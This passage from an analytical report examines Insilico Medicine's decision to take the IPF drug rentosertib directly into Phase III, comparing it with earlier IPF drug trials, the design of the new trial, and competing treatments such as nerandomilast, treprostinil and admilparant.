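On the August call, Zhavoronkov said that selling a drug early can be a poor bargain because large companies do not like novelty until the drug has shown efficacy in "a real, usually large clinical trial". After that, they will pay a lot for it. By that standard, a trial of 71 patients was too small to get the best price for a drug with a new target. He also wanted to avoid selling to a partner with so many other projects that it might drop the drug after Phase II. Insilico still holds the global rights to rentosertib, so it can license the drug later, at a much higher price if Phase III succeeds and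 probably for very little if it fails.

Insilico may also have had a promotional motive, since another Phase II trial would not have attracted the same attention. The company listed its shares in December 2025, and it pointed out in its interim report that rentosertib has advanced further than the drugs of comparable companies. Nothing shows that promotion influenced the choice of trial.

Harvard Business School has a teaching case on the programme, *Insilico's Rentosertib Dilemma: A Star in the Pipeline?*, which Insilico Medicine (2026) publicised in February. Teaching cases usually give students a decision to argue about without endorsing an answer. The company's announcement highlights the case's description of rentosertib as the first drug with both an AI-discovered target and an AI-designed structure to enter Phase II, but that distinction has no bearing on whether a Phase IIb trial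 was necessary.

In the Phase III announcement from Insilico Medicine (2026), Carol Satler, who leads the company's trials outside cancer, said that the Phase IIa results "gave us the confidence" to run a larger and longer trial. That confidence would also have justified a Phase IIb trial. The announcement also mentions inClinico, Insilico's software for predicting trial outcomes, but a forecast cannot replace missing data on dose.

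### Drugs that looked good early and then failed

Cruwys doubted that rentosertib would succeed in a larger trial. He said Insilico had used the same kinds of pathways, datasets and animal models as the rest of the industry, and that this approach to IPF had produced no new drug in 14 years. The US has since approved a new drug, nerandomilast, but most of the failures he had in mind came late in testing, after encouraging early results. The table compares four of these failures with nerandomilast and rentosertib.

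| Drug | Early trial | Early change in FVC, drug and placebo | Later trial | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients, 12 weeks | +8 mL and −87 mL | Two trials, 1,306 patients in total, stopped early | No significant benefit; more deaths on the drug in one trial |
| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients, 48 weeks | −129 mL and −308 mL | 356 patients, 48 weeks | −260 mL and −330 mL, a gap that could be chance |
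| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117 patients, 28 weeks | −2.5 and −4.8 percentage points of predicted FVC | 664 patients, 52 weeks, stopped early | −236 mL and −215 mL, slightly worse on the drug |
| Bexotegrast | 119 patients, 12 weeks | About +30 mL and −111 mL at the highest dose | About 360 patients, planned for 52 weeks, stopped early | More patients on the drug got worse |
| Nerandomilast | 147 patients, 12 weeks | +6 mL and −82 mL without background treatment; +3 mL and −59 mL with it | 1,177 patients, 52 weeks | Slower decline than on placebo |
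| Rentosertib | 71 patients, 12 weeks | +98 mL and −20 mL at the highest once-daily dose | 320 patients, 52 weeks | Expected in 2029 |

Ziritaxestat is the closest precedent for Insilico's decision. It blocked autotaxin, an enzyme that no approved IPF drug targets. In its Phase IIa trial, FLORA, 17 patients took the drug for 12 weeks, about as many as took rentosertib at 60 mg once a day. The developers, Galapagos and Gilead, then went straight to two large Phase III trials, ISABELA 1 and 2. In the first, patients on the higher dose lost 125 mL of FVC a year, compared with 147 mL on placebo. In the second, the figures were 174 and 177 mL. About 9% of patients on either dose died in the second trial, compared with about 5% on placebo. The companies stopped both trials in 2021 after an independent committee judged that the benefits no longer justified the risks.

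ISABELA tested two doses and neither worked, so choosing a better dose might not have helped ziritaxestat. But a Phase IIb trial could have revealed the lack of benefit with a few hundred patients instead of 1,306. The precedent is inexact because FLORA excluded people taking other antifibrotics and had only six patients on placebo. GENESIS-IPF was three times as large and included patients taking other antifibrotics, though it showed no clear benefit in them.

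Bexotegrast resembles rentosertib in other ways. It blocked two integrins, proteins that help release TGF-β, and its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, tested four doses in a 12-week trial that allowed background treatment. FVC rose at the highest dose and fell on placebo. The difference, about 140 mL, was larger than rentosertib's. Carriera and colleagues describe the early safety results as favourable. In the longer trial, BEACON-IPF, they report an unfavourable risk-benefit balance at higher doses, with more adverse events related to disease progression.

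Pliant abandoned BEACON-IPF, a combined Phase IIb/III trial, before it grew to full Phase III size. The combined design therefore limited how many patients were exposed to the drug, though patients were harmed before the problem became clear. Rentosertib's Phase III trial could also stop early if similar harm appeared, but it would have no lower-dose group to show whether the harm depended on the dose.

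The other two failures had better early evidence than rentosertib. Pamrevlumab, FibroGen's antibody against a growth factor involved in scarring, had a placebo-controlled Phase II trial lasting 48 weeks, four times as long as GENESIS-IPF. Its apparent benefit shrank from about 180 mL in that trial to 70 mL in Phase III. Serious adverse events were no more common than with placebo, so the drug failed on efficacy alone. A trial with about 50 patients per group can mislead even when it lasts nearly a year, so a longer Phase II trial would not necessarily have made rentosertib a safe bet.

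Roche took zinpentraxin alfa, a manufactured version of a human blood protein, into Phase III after a 28-week Phase II trial. It stopped the Phase III trial, STARSCAPE, when an interim analysis suggested almost no chance of success. Researchers who re-examined the Phase II data found that a few placebo patients with extreme falls in FVC accounted for much of the apparent benefit. GENESIS-IPF is vulnerable to the same problem, since one or two odd breathing tests could explain the change in its placebo figure.

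Rentosertib differs from the failed drugs in one encouraging respect. Ziritaxestat and bexotegrast looked good mainly because their small placebo groups did badly. Those patients lost 87 and 111 mL respectively in 12 weeks, well above the roughly 52 mL expected from the ELEVATE-IPF results. In GENESIS-IPF, the placebo group lost less than expected, and over 80% of the difference between the groups came from improvement in patients taking the drug. A placebo group that did unusually badly therefore can't explain the result, but chance improvement in the treatment group still could, because only 18 patients took that dose.

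The four failures among the five completed programmes in the table show how early results shrink in later trials. Companies take forward the drugs with the most impressive Phase II results, and some of those results are partly due to luck, which the next trial is unlikely to repeat. The smaller the early trial, the more luck can affect its results. The table can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the four drugs were chosen for having failed.

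### Drugs whose early results held up

Nerandomilast shows that promising results from a short trial can hold up in Phase III. In its Phase II trial, 147 patients took either 18 mg of the drug twice a day or placebo for 12 weeks. FVC stayed roughly level on the drug and fell on placebo, a difference of 88 mL in patients without background treatment and 62 mL in those with it. Its developer, Boehringer Ingelheim, then skipped a separate Phase IIb trial, as Insilico has done, and the drug succeeded in Phase III.

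The gap in Phase III was 69 mL at 52 weeks on the same dose, so the early difference lasted but did not grow. If rentosertib behaves the same way, its benefit at one year will probably be no larger than its gap at 12 weeks.

Boehringer took the slower route with nintedanib. It first ran a year-long Phase II trial, TOMORROW, which compared four doses with placebo in 432 patients. Patients on the highest dose lost about 60 mL of FVC a year, compared with 190 mL on placebo, and the lower doses were less effective. Boehringer then tested the highest dose in two Phase III trials, and both met their primary endpoint.

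Skipping Phase IIb was therefore not reckless in itself, but Boehringer had stronger early evidence than Insilico when it did so with nerandomilast. Its early trial was twice the size of GENESIS-IPF, gave every treated patient the same dose and found a benefit both with and without background treatment. In Phase III, Boehringer added a 9 mg group in case its original dose was not the best one, and recruited 1,177 patients. Insilico is testing a single regimen in just over a quarter as many patients.

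## How the Phase III trial is designed

GENESIS-IPF-3 is a double-blind trial in which people with IPF are randomly assigned to rentosertib or placebo and stay in that group for all 52 weeks. Proffitt calls the design "surprisingly traditional" for a company so attached to new technology. Insilico has not announced several of the detailed rules, some of which will affect what the result means. The table compares the announced features with those of the Phase IIa trial.

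| Feature | GENESIS-IPF-3 (Phase III) | GENESIS-IPF (Phase IIa) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 320 planned | 71 |
| Centres | 47 planned, all in China | 22, all in China |
| Treatment period | 52 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Groups | Rentosertib and placebo | Three rentosertib regimens and placebo |
| Dose | Once-daily tablets, strength not announced | 30 mg once daily, 30 mg twice daily, 60 mg once daily |
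| Allocation ratio | Not announced | Roughly equal groups |
| Age | Over 40 | 40 or over |
| Lung function at entry | Reduced FVC, limits not announced | FVC at least 40% of expected, DLCO 25% to 80% |
| Background treatment | Not announced | Allowed if stable for more than eight weeks |
| Primary endpoint | Annual rate of FVC decline | Percentage of patients with an adverse event |

### The investigators and centres

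Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, who led the Phase IIa trial, is also the lead investigator of Phase III. His co-leaders are Nanshan Zhong, a prominent respiratory physician and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Chang Chen, president of Shanghai Pulmonary Hospital. In Insilico Medicine's July release, Chen described seeing the drug's "potential to control and even reverse the progression of IPF". That claim is stronger than the Phase IIa data support, and such high expectations are one reason the trial needs blinding.

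In the same release, Xu also called for consistent data across centres. With 320 patients at 47 hospitals, the average centre will treat about seven. A machine that always reads 50 mL too high causes little error, because investigators compare each patient's later readings with earlier ones from the same place. A new machine or technician halfway through the year is a bigger problem, because the resulting shift in readings can look like a change in the patient's lungs.

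The recruitment plan looks feasible based on Phase IIa, in which 22 centres enrolled 71 patients in roughly 11 months, or about 0.3 patients per centre per month. The company's timetable for Phase III requires slightly less than that from each centre. But other trials may compete for the same patients. FindATrial's *HEC585 tablets for people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF)* describes a Phase III trial with a site in Beijing and a planned enrolment of 472 people, and Syfrah lists another, of a drug called HSK44459, with a target of 420.

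### Where the trial takes place

Insilico has been inconsistent about where the trial is taking place. In an August announcement about an award nomination, Insilico Medicine (2026) twice called it a "global" Phase III study. But according to the company's Chinese release and a July report in the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, all 47 centres are in China. In its interim report, published eight days after the award announcement, the company also said it had started the trial in China, as did Ren on the August results call.

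The trial is in China. In the interim report's table of drug programmes, rentosertib's row lists China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) as the regulator and lacks the note that marks trials run in several countries. The word "Global" in that row is in the territory column, which appears to show where Insilico holds the rights to each drug.

According to the same report, Insilico has put its US application to test the oral drug on inactive status, so it cannot currently enrol patients there. The trial is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT07687459, but that American registry includes studies from all over the world, so the listing doesn't mean that Insilico can enrol US patients. The trial is also listed in China's registry as CTR20262475.

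Even if the Phase III trial clearly succeeded, rentosertib would therefore still have no efficacy data from patients outside China, which is already a weakness of the Phase IIa evidence.

### Who can join and what they take

Participants must be over 40 and have a diagnosis of IPF and a reduced FVC, according to Proffitt. Insilico has not announced how low FVC or DLCO may be, and these limits vary between trials. BEACON-IPF, the abandoned trial of bexotegrast, required an FVC of at least 45% of the expected value and a DLCO from 30% to just under 90%, according to its record on ctis.eu. Insilico's Phase IIa trial set both minimums lower, so it accepted sicker patients, but its lower DLCO maximum excluded some people with milder disease.

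Lower limits on lung function for entry make the results relevant to more of the people who need treatment, but they also admit patients who are more likely to die or become too ill for breathing tests during the year, which leaves gaps in the data. Higher limits would make the data more complete, but doctors would have to guess whether the drug helps people with advanced disease.

Insilico has said that patients will take tablets once a day, but it has not disclosed the dose. A once-daily schedule rules out one of the three Phase IIa regimens, 30 mg twice a day. The most likely dose is 60 mg, because Insilico bases its case for the drug on the FVC result in that group. This is an inference, and the company could have used its data on blood levels to choose a new dose.

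Insilico also hasn't announced how many patients will take the drug and how many will take placebo. With a 1:1 ratio, each group would have 160 patients. A 2:1 ratio would put about 213 on rentosertib and 107 on placebo, which would make patients more willing to join a year-long trial. For a given standard deviation, the standard error of the treatment difference would be only about 6% larger than with a 1:1 ratio. The larger drug group would also make uncommon harms easier to detect. If the drug caused severe liver injury in one patient in 100, investigators would have an 80% chance of seeing at least one case among 160 people and an 88% chance among 213.

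Liver monitoring is the most important safety detail missing from the company's statements, because seven patients in Phase IIa stopped treatment over liver problems. Trials normally manage this risk with regular blood tests for enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells, and their protocols set the enzyme levels at which a patient must pause or stop the drug. Doctors also check whether bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears, rises at the same time, since the combination can signal serious liver injury.

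A strict rule for stopping treatment protects patients, but it can shrink the measured benefit. Suppose rentosertib preserves 100 mL of FVC over a year in people who keep taking it, and a fifth of the group stops early and gains nothing. If investigators continue to measure everyone, as they should, the average benefit will be 80 mL.

### Why the rule on background treatment matters

In its statements about Phase III, Insilico does not say whether patients may take nintedanib, pirfenidone or another approved antifibrotic during the trial. The protocol could bar these drugs, require one of them or leave the choice to patients and their doctors, and the same FVC result would mean something different in each case.

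If the protocol bars other antifibrotics, the trial will test whether rentosertib works better than no antifibrotic. The Phase IIa results suggest that this design would give the drug its best chance, because the apparent benefit was largest in patients taking nothing else. Such a trial is evidently still possible, since the HSK44459 trial listed on Syfrah takes this approach. But half or a third of the patients would go a year without any drug known to slow their disease. Those willing to join might mainly be people who could not tolerate the older drugs, could not afford them or did not want them. Even if the trial succeeded, doctors would not learn from it whether to add rentosertib for patients already on nintedanib.

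Requiring background treatment would settle that last question and give every patient at least one proven drug. But a benefit would be harder to show, because the older drugs would already have slowed the decline in the placebo group, leaving less for rentosertib to prevent, and Phase IIa gave no clear sign of an added benefit. Combining the drugs could also worsen side effects.

Insilico's Phase IIa trial allowed background treatment without requiring it. BEACON-IPF did the same for patients who had been on a stable dose for at least 12 weeks. The 12-week minimum matters because a patient who has just started nintedanib may decline more slowly for that reason alone. These precedents make it most likely that Phase III will also allow background treatment without requiring it.

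Under that rule, the trial would measure an average of two effects, so its result would depend partly on which patients enrolled. Suppose rentosertib preserves 80 mL a year in patients who take it alone and 20 mL in those who add it to an older drug. The average benefit would be 50 mL if half the patients were also taking an older drug and 32 mL if 80% were, even though the benefit within each group was unchanged.

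Investigators can at least keep the mix of background treatments equal in the two groups by sorting patients by treatment before randomising them. Nerandomilast's Phase III trial did this. Insilico has not said whether it will do the same.

The protocol also needs a rule for patients who start an antifibrotic during the trial. Patients on placebo may do so more often because they are getting worse, which would narrow the difference between the groups. One trial in the EU Clinical Trials Register barred patients from starting an antifibrotic and counted doing so as disease progression. Another option is to compare all patients as randomised, whether or not they start one, which is closer to real life but can understate the trial drug's own effect.

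Even with these rules, GENESIS-IPF-3 can't show whether rentosertib is better than an existing drug, because it has no group taking an existing drug in place of rentosertib. The HEC585 trial compares its new drug with both placebo and the existing drug pirfenidone, according to FindATrial. The pirfenidone comparison is open-label, meaning that patients know what they are taking, so it is less reliable than the blinded comparison with placebo.

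### The primary endpoint

The trial's primary endpoint is the annual rate of decline in FVC over 52 weeks. Investigators measure each patient's FVC repeatedly and fit a straight line through the readings. The slope of the line is the rate of decline.

Suppose a patient blows out 2,800 mL at the start, then 2,790, 2,720, 2,650 and 2,640 mL at weeks 13, 26, 39 and 52. (Insilico has not announced its visit schedule, so these weeks are only an example.) The last reading is 160 mL below the first. The best-fitting line falls from 2,812 to 2,628 mL, a decline of 184 mL a year. The line's decline is larger because it also uses the three readings in between, which suggest that the first reading was slightly low and the last slightly high.

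With only five readings, a slope is slightly more precise than subtracting the last reading from the first. Its standard error is about 11% smaller if the only source of error is random variation between breathing tests, and more visits would increase that advantage. The slope can also use readings from patients who leave early. If this patient had dropped out after week 39, the first four readings would still give an estimate, 208 mL a year, but it would assume that the decline continued at the same pace.

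Statisticians usually fit one model to all the patients. It estimates an average slope for each group while allowing patients to start at different volumes and decline at different speeds. If the average slope were −180 mL a year on placebo and −110 mL a year on rentosertib, the treatment difference would be 70 mL a year.

A straight line fits the effect of a drug that steadily slows FVC decline, but it fits rentosertib's less well if the Phase IIa pattern is real, because FVC in that trial rose within 12 weeks. The table shows four hypothetical patients, with volumes in millilitres and slopes in millilitres a year.

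| Pattern | Start | Week 13 | Week 26 | Week 39 | Week 52 | Slope, all readings | Slope without the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | 2,800 | 2,750 | 2,700 | 2,650 | 2,600 | −200 | −200 |
| Loss at half the speed | 2,800 | 2,775 | 2,750 | 2,725 | 2,700 | −100 | −100 |
| Early gain that lasts | 2,800 | 2,850 | 2,800 | 2,750 | 2,700 | −120 | −200 |
| Early gain that fades | 2,800 | 2,900 | 2,800 | 2,700 | 2,600 | −240 | −400 |

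The second and third patients finish the year with the same lung volume, but the one with the early gain has a steeper slope. If the analysis leaves out the starting reading, it shows no benefit for that patient. The fourth patient has a higher lung volume than the first for most of the year and the same volume at the end, but appears to be declining faster.

Insilico has not announced whether its analysis includes the starting FVC reading. Nerandomilast's Phase III trial avoided much of this problem by using the change in FVC from the start to week 52 as its primary endpoint. Insilico could also report that change to help readers tell an early gain from a lasting slowdown in FVC decline.

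### The secondary endpoints

The Chinese release lists three secondary endpoints: time to first disease progression, change in DLCO, and quality of life measured by questionnaire. Its wording does not rule out others.

Time to first progression is the number of days until a patient's disease worsens, as defined by the trial. Patients who reach the end of the trial without worsening count as progression-free up to that point. Insilico has not published its definition. In the Phase II trial of admilparant, progression meant a relative fall of at least 10% in FVC as a percentage of the expected value, a sudden flare-up, a hospital stay for any reason, or death, according to MIMS's *Admilparant shows promise in idiopathic, progressive pulmonary fibrosis* (2025).

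A measure like this captures events that a slope can miss. A patient who dies in the fifth month may leave only two or three FVC readings, and those may look quite good. But the measure also discards a lot of information. For someone who starts at 2,800 mL, a 10% fall is 280 mL, so the patient in the earlier example, who was losing 184 mL a year, would probably not count as having progressed, and neither would a patient losing half as much. The result would depend mainly on the people who decline fastest or fall seriously ill, and under the admilparant definition a hospital stay for a broken hip would count as much as a death.

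DLCO should help to explain any change in FVC. If both improve, it is more likely that more of the lung is working and not just that patients are blowing harder. But DLCO can also fall without any new scarring if a patient becomes anaemic, because haemoglobin takes up the carbon monoxide used in the test. BEACON-IPF adjusted its entry DLCO readings for haemoglobin.

The company has not said which quality-of-life questionnaire the trial uses. A cough questionnaire could show a benefit that a broader one would miss, while a broader one might also measure the burden of diarrhoea. Diarrhoea could also lead some patients to guess that they are on the drug, which might affect their answers.

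Testing several secondary endpoints also raises the chance of a false positive. If the drug did nothing and the three results were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold would be about 14%. Sponsors commonly limit this risk by testing the endpoints in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. Insilico has not announced whether it will do so.

Proffitt reports that investigators will also collect data on patients' proteins to study how rentosertib works and which other diseases it might treat. The Phase IIa protein analysis covered only 42 people for 12 weeks, so a year of samples from a larger group would improve on it considerably.

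### After week 52

Patients who want to stay on the drug after 52 weeks can join an open-label extension, in which everyone knowingly takes rentosertib. Proffitt reports that it will run until the company files its new drug application, the request for permission to sell the drug. Proffitt doesn't say whether patients from the placebo group can switch to rentosertib in the extension, but extensions often allow this, and it would make a year on placebo easier to accept.

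The extension will be most useful for assessing safety. On the company's timetable, the first patients could take rentosertib for about two and a half years beyond the main trial, long enough to reveal slow-developing liver problems. The extension will be much less useful for judging benefit, because it has no placebo group and the patients who choose to continue are likely to be those who tolerated the drug and felt it was helping.

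## What existing treatments achieve

GENESIS-IPF-3 compares rentosertib only with placebo, so the drug's value to patients will also depend on the treatments they can already get. Both the United States and China have approved three drugs for IPF: nintedanib, pirfenidone and nerandomilast. The first two have been on the American market since 2014. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved nerandomilast in October 2025, and China's NMPA did so late the same year. Some recent papers omit nerandomilast from the approved drugs, including one from June 2026 by Novara and colleagues that lists only nintedanib and pirfenidone.

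### The pivotal trials

Boehringer Ingelheim tested nintedanib in twin year-long trials, INPULSIS-1 and INPULSIS-2, which excluded people taking pirfenidone. *Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Richeldi, du Bois and colleagues, 2014) reported that FVC fell by 240 mL a year on placebo in the first trial and 207 mL in the second. On nintedanib it fell by about 114 mL in both, so the drug roughly halved the decline.

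The evidence for pirfenidone was less consistent. *Pirfenidone in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (CAPACITY)* (Noble, Albera and colleagues, 2011) described two trials of nearly the same design, one showing a clear benefit at 72 weeks and the other almost none. The FDA asked for another trial, ASCEND. Its entry rules favoured patients who were likely to get worse, because a drug that slows decline has little measurable effect in people who are stable. *A Phase 3 Trial of Pirfenidone in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (King, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) reported a large benefit in ASCEND.

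Patients in FIBRONEER-IPF, the trial of nerandomilast, could stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone, and most did. *Nerandomilast in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Richeldi, Azuma and colleagues, 2025) reports the 52-week results. Patients then stayed on their assigned treatment until the last patient had finished. *Nerandomilast in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Oldham, Azuma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the whole period, about 16 months on average.

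The table gives the main figures, with the drug first and placebo second in each pair. For pirfenidone and nerandomilast, it covers only the highest dose. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups. A value below 1 favours the drug, but if the confidence interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

| | Nintedanib: INPULSIS-1 and -2 | Pirfenidone: ASCEND | Pirfenidone: CAPACITY (two trials) | Nerandomilast: FIBRONEER-IPF |
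|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,066 in total | 555 | 779 in total | 1,177 |
| Time of FVC result | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | 72 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Background antifibrotic | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | 78% of patients |
| FVC change on drug | −115 and −114 mL a year | −235 mL | −8.0 and −9.0 points of predicted FVC | −115 mL |
| FVC change on placebo | −240 and −207 mL a year | −428 mL | −12.4 and −9.6 points | −184 mL |
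| Treatment difference (95% confidence interval) | 125 mL (78 to 173) and 94 mL (45 to 143) | 193 mL | 4.4 and 0.6 points | 69 mL (30 to 107) |
| Deaths | 5.5% and 7.8% | 4.0% and 7.2% | 6% and 8% | 6.6% and 10.7% |
| Flare-ups | Hazard ratio 1.15 in the first trial, 0.38 in the second | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Flare-up or death: 13.8% and 17.3% |
| Most common side effect | Diarrhoea, 62% and 18% | Nausea, 36% and 13% | Nausea, 36% and 17% | Diarrhoea, about 42% and 19% |
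| Stopped because of adverse events | 19% and 13% | 14% and 11% | 15% and 9% | 16% and 13% |

Fewer patients died on the drug in every column, but no single programme had enough deaths to establish whether the drug reduces mortality. The best evidence is for pirfenidone. When King and colleagues combined ASCEND with the first year of CAPACITY, 3.5% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 6.7% on placebo, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For nerandomilast, the hazard ratio for death was 0.66 at the higher dose (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.08). FIBRONEER-IPF had less time than planned to record deaths because it recruited so fast, with screening taking about seven months instead of 15. Between the first analysis and the last, deaths rose from 75 to 104 and the hazard ratio moved in the drug's favour.

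Flare-ups are harder to interpret. The two INPULSIS trials tested the same drug with the same design, yet one showed a large reduction in flare-ups and the other showed none. In FIBRONEER-IPF, the main secondary endpoint was the time to a first flare-up, hospital stay for a breathing problem, or death. Nerandomilast had no effect on it (hazard ratio 0.99 at the higher dose), even though it slowed the loss of FVC. Oldham and colleagues suggest that investigators in different countries may not have identified these events consistently. They may be right, but the result also means that a modest FVC benefit doesn't guarantee fewer such events within a year or so.

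Rentosertib also has to compare well with existing treatments on side effects. Nintedanib causes diarrhoea in most patients. In the INPULSIS trials it also raised liver enzymes to at least three times the normal limit in about 5% of patients, compared with under 1% on placebo. Pirfenidone causes nausea and rashes, and makes skin burn more easily in sunlight. Drug-induced liver injury was no more common with nerandomilast than with placebo, so doctors will have an alternative if the liver problems in rentosertib's Phase IIa trial prove to be frequent and caused by the drug.

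Nerandomilast's advantage may also grow with time. By week 76, patients on the higher dose had lost 138 mL of FVC and those on placebo 262 mL, a difference of 124 mL (95% confidence interval 76 to 173), compared with 69 mL at a year. Some of the increase probably comes from a change in method. The 52-week analysis assigned a poor FVC value to patients who had died, whereas the 76-week analysis filled in no values and assumed that missing patients would have followed their group's trend. Only 650 of the 1,177 patients had a reading at week 76. But the curves kept separating, as they should if the drug continues to slow the decline.

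### Why nerandomilast's result depends on background treatment

At the start of FIBRONEER-IPF, 535 patients were taking nintedanib, 380 were taking pirfenidone and 262 were taking neither. The 69 mL difference is therefore an average over three different groups. The next table shows the higher dose's results in each group, again with the drug first where there are two figures.

| | No background drug | With nintedanib | With pirfenidone |
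|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio, flare-up, respiratory hospital stay or death | 0.62 (0.35 to 1.10) | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.64) | 1.28 (0.77 to 2.12) |
| Hazard ratio, death | 0.26 (0.07 to 0.91) | 0.64 (0.30 to 1.37) | 1.12 (0.51 to 2.47) |
| Diarrhoea | 28% and 8% | 62% and 31% | 24% and 8% |
| Stopped because of adverse events | 9% and 13% | 23% and 14% | 11% and 12% |

Patients on nerandomilast alone seem to have done best, probably in part because no other drug was already slowing their disease. The difference in deaths looks large but is based on few events, and the researchers ran many such comparisons without adjusting for their number. Patients who take no older antifibrotic may also differ in other ways, such as having milder disease or having already stopped taking the older drugs.

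The trial drug is difficult to tolerate with nintedanib because both cause diarrhoea, which affected 62% of patients taking the two together. About 13% of patients on the combination stopped the trial drug because of diarrhoea, compared with 1% of those taking nintedanib and placebo. Stopping treatment would lower the average benefit.

Pirfenidone roughly halves the level of nerandomilast in the blood. A patient taking 18 mg with pirfenidone therefore has about the same exposure as someone taking 9 mg without it. A patient taking 9 mg with pirfenidone has about the same exposure as someone taking 4.5 mg without it, and nerandomilast did not work at that level.

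This interaction also distorts the comparison between the two doses. Across all patients, the 9 mg dose preserved 45 mL of FVC compared with placebo, well short of the 69 mL for 18 mg. But about 32% of patients were on pirfenidone. If the lower dose did nothing for them, its average benefit in everyone else must have been about

45 mL ÷ 0.68 ≈ 66 mL

which is almost the same as the overall figure for 18 mg. The higher dose may therefore be better mainly because it leaves enough of the drug in patients who also take pirfenidone.

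Something similar could explain why rentosertib's Phase IIa trial showed so little benefit in patients on background treatment. If one of the older drugs lowers the level of rentosertib, patients taking that drug might need a higher dose, but if the drugs act on overlapping signals, a higher dose would not help much. Blood levels of rentosertib from the Phase III trial could distinguish between these explanations if Insilico reports them separately for patients on nintedanib, on pirfenidone and on neither.

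### Drugs that could arrive first

Insilico expects initial Phase III results in December 2029. At least one more drug will probably have reached the American market by then.

The drug nearest to approval for IPF is inhaled treprostinil, which United Therapeutics already sells as Tyvaso for high blood pressure in the lungs. Patients inhale it through a nebuliser four times a day. *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF* (McCrear, 2026) reports that the FDA has accepted the company's application to add IPF to the drug's approved uses and should finish its review in late April 2027.

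Two 52-week Phase III trials support the application. TETON-1 had 299 patients in each group, and the median loss of FVC was 43.3 mL on treprostinil and 196.2 mL on placebo, according to The Priority Review's *Inhaled treprostinil in IPF* (2026), which summarizes the trial's registry record. The estimated treatment difference was 130.1 mL (95% confidence interval 82.2 to 178.1). McCrear gives 111.8 mL for the two trials together, which implies a difference of roughly 95 mL in TETON-2.

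Treprostinil also reduced a combined measure of serious events, which nerandomilast did not. In TETON-1, 32% of patients on treprostinil died, went into hospital with a breathing problem or lost at least a tenth of their FVC, compared with 44% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.67 in TETON-1 and 0.71 in TETON-2. However, the TETON measure includes a fall in FVC and the nerandomilast measure does not, so a drug that acts on FVC alone could improve the first without changing the second.

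Counting only each patient's first event can also hide later ones. If a patient loses a tenth of their FVC in March, a hospital stay in June isn't counted. *Inhaled Treprostinil Reduces Recurrent IPF Events, With Steven Nathan, MD* (Nathan, 2026) presents a reanalysis of TETON-2 that counts every event, with 126 on treprostinil and 161 on placebo. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the planned one, but it suggests that the benefit extends past the first event.

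Treprostinil and nerandomilast probably work in related ways. Both raise cyclic AMP, a signal inside cells that restrains fibroblasts. Treprostinil does this by stimulating a receptor, and nerandomilast by blocking an enzyme that breaks cyclic AMP down. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, caution that most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from cultured cells and laboratory models. Rentosertib acts on other signals, so it might add to the effect of either drug. It would also be far more convenient than treprostinil inhaled through a nebuliser.

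Admilparant, from Bristol Myers Squibb, is a twice-daily tablet that blocks a receptor for lysophosphatidic acid, a fatty molecule that activates fibroblasts. In Phase II, 67% of the IPF patients were taking a background antifibrotic, according to CHEST Physician's *Admilparant phase 2 results raise hopes for combination treatment in pulmonary fibrosis*. *Effect of admilparant, an LPA1 antagonist, on disease progression in pulmonary fibrosis* reports that the 60 mg dose delayed progression over 26 weeks, with a hazard ratio of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.95).

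Bristol Myers announced the outcome of the Phase III trial, ALOFT-IPF, on 12 October 2026. About 1,255 patients took 60 mg, 120 mg or placebo twice a day (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). The 60 mg dose significantly reduced the loss of FVC at 52 weeks. The 120 mg dose also reduced it, but not by a statistically significant amount. The company has not published the size of either effect. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets called the high-dose result "confounding" (Gardner, 2026, *Bristol Myers dips on 'confounding' lung drug results*).

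Chance may explain why admilparant succeeded at 60 mg but failed at 120 mg in ALOFT-IPF. In FIBRONEER-IPF, with about 390 patients per group, the treatment difference had a standard error of about 20 mL, so it had to reach about 39 mL to be significant. ALOFT-IPF had slightly larger groups, and its threshold was probably similar, or a bit higher if the analysis allowed for testing two doses. Measured differences of 45 mL at the lower dose and 35 mL at the higher dose would produce the announced result even if the two doses were equally good. Side effects are a less likely explanation, since the company says few patients on either dose stopped treatment because of them. If the doses differed only by chance, admilparant's benefit is modest. A much larger benefit at 60 mg would make the failure of 120 mg hard to explain.

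In *Bristol Myers trial revisions shake confidence in new class of fibrosis drugs*, Gardner (2026) reported that a company spokesperson confirmed a "limited number" of liver-related events in testing, including one death. Nobody has established whether admilparant caused them. In *Patient death in BMS pulmonary fibrosis trial raises questions, but analysts unshaken*, Incorvaia (2026) reported that analysts quickly played down the wider implications for drugs of this type. The October announcement gave no figures for serious adverse events or deaths, so the liver risk remains unclear.

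No regulator has approved admilparant yet. Bristol Myers plans to apply once it has analysed ALOFT-IPF in full, and it expects results from a companion trial in other progressive scarring diseases in early 2027. It has also registered a long-term safety study for 1,706 people who complete either trial. The study's CTIS entry, *A Study to Evaluate the Long-term Safety and Tolerability of Admilparant*, lists China among the participating countries, so the company will have some data from Chinese patients if it seeks approval there.

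Deupirfenidone, which is further behind in development, is pirfenidone with three hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. This changes how the body handles the drug. In ELEVATE-IPF, its 257-patient Phase IIb trial, patients on the higher of two doses lost 21.5 mL of forced vital capacity (FVC) in 26 weeks, 91.0 mL less than patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 169.7), according to HCPLive's *Deupirfenidone Slows FVC Decline in Phase 2b IPF Trial* (2026).

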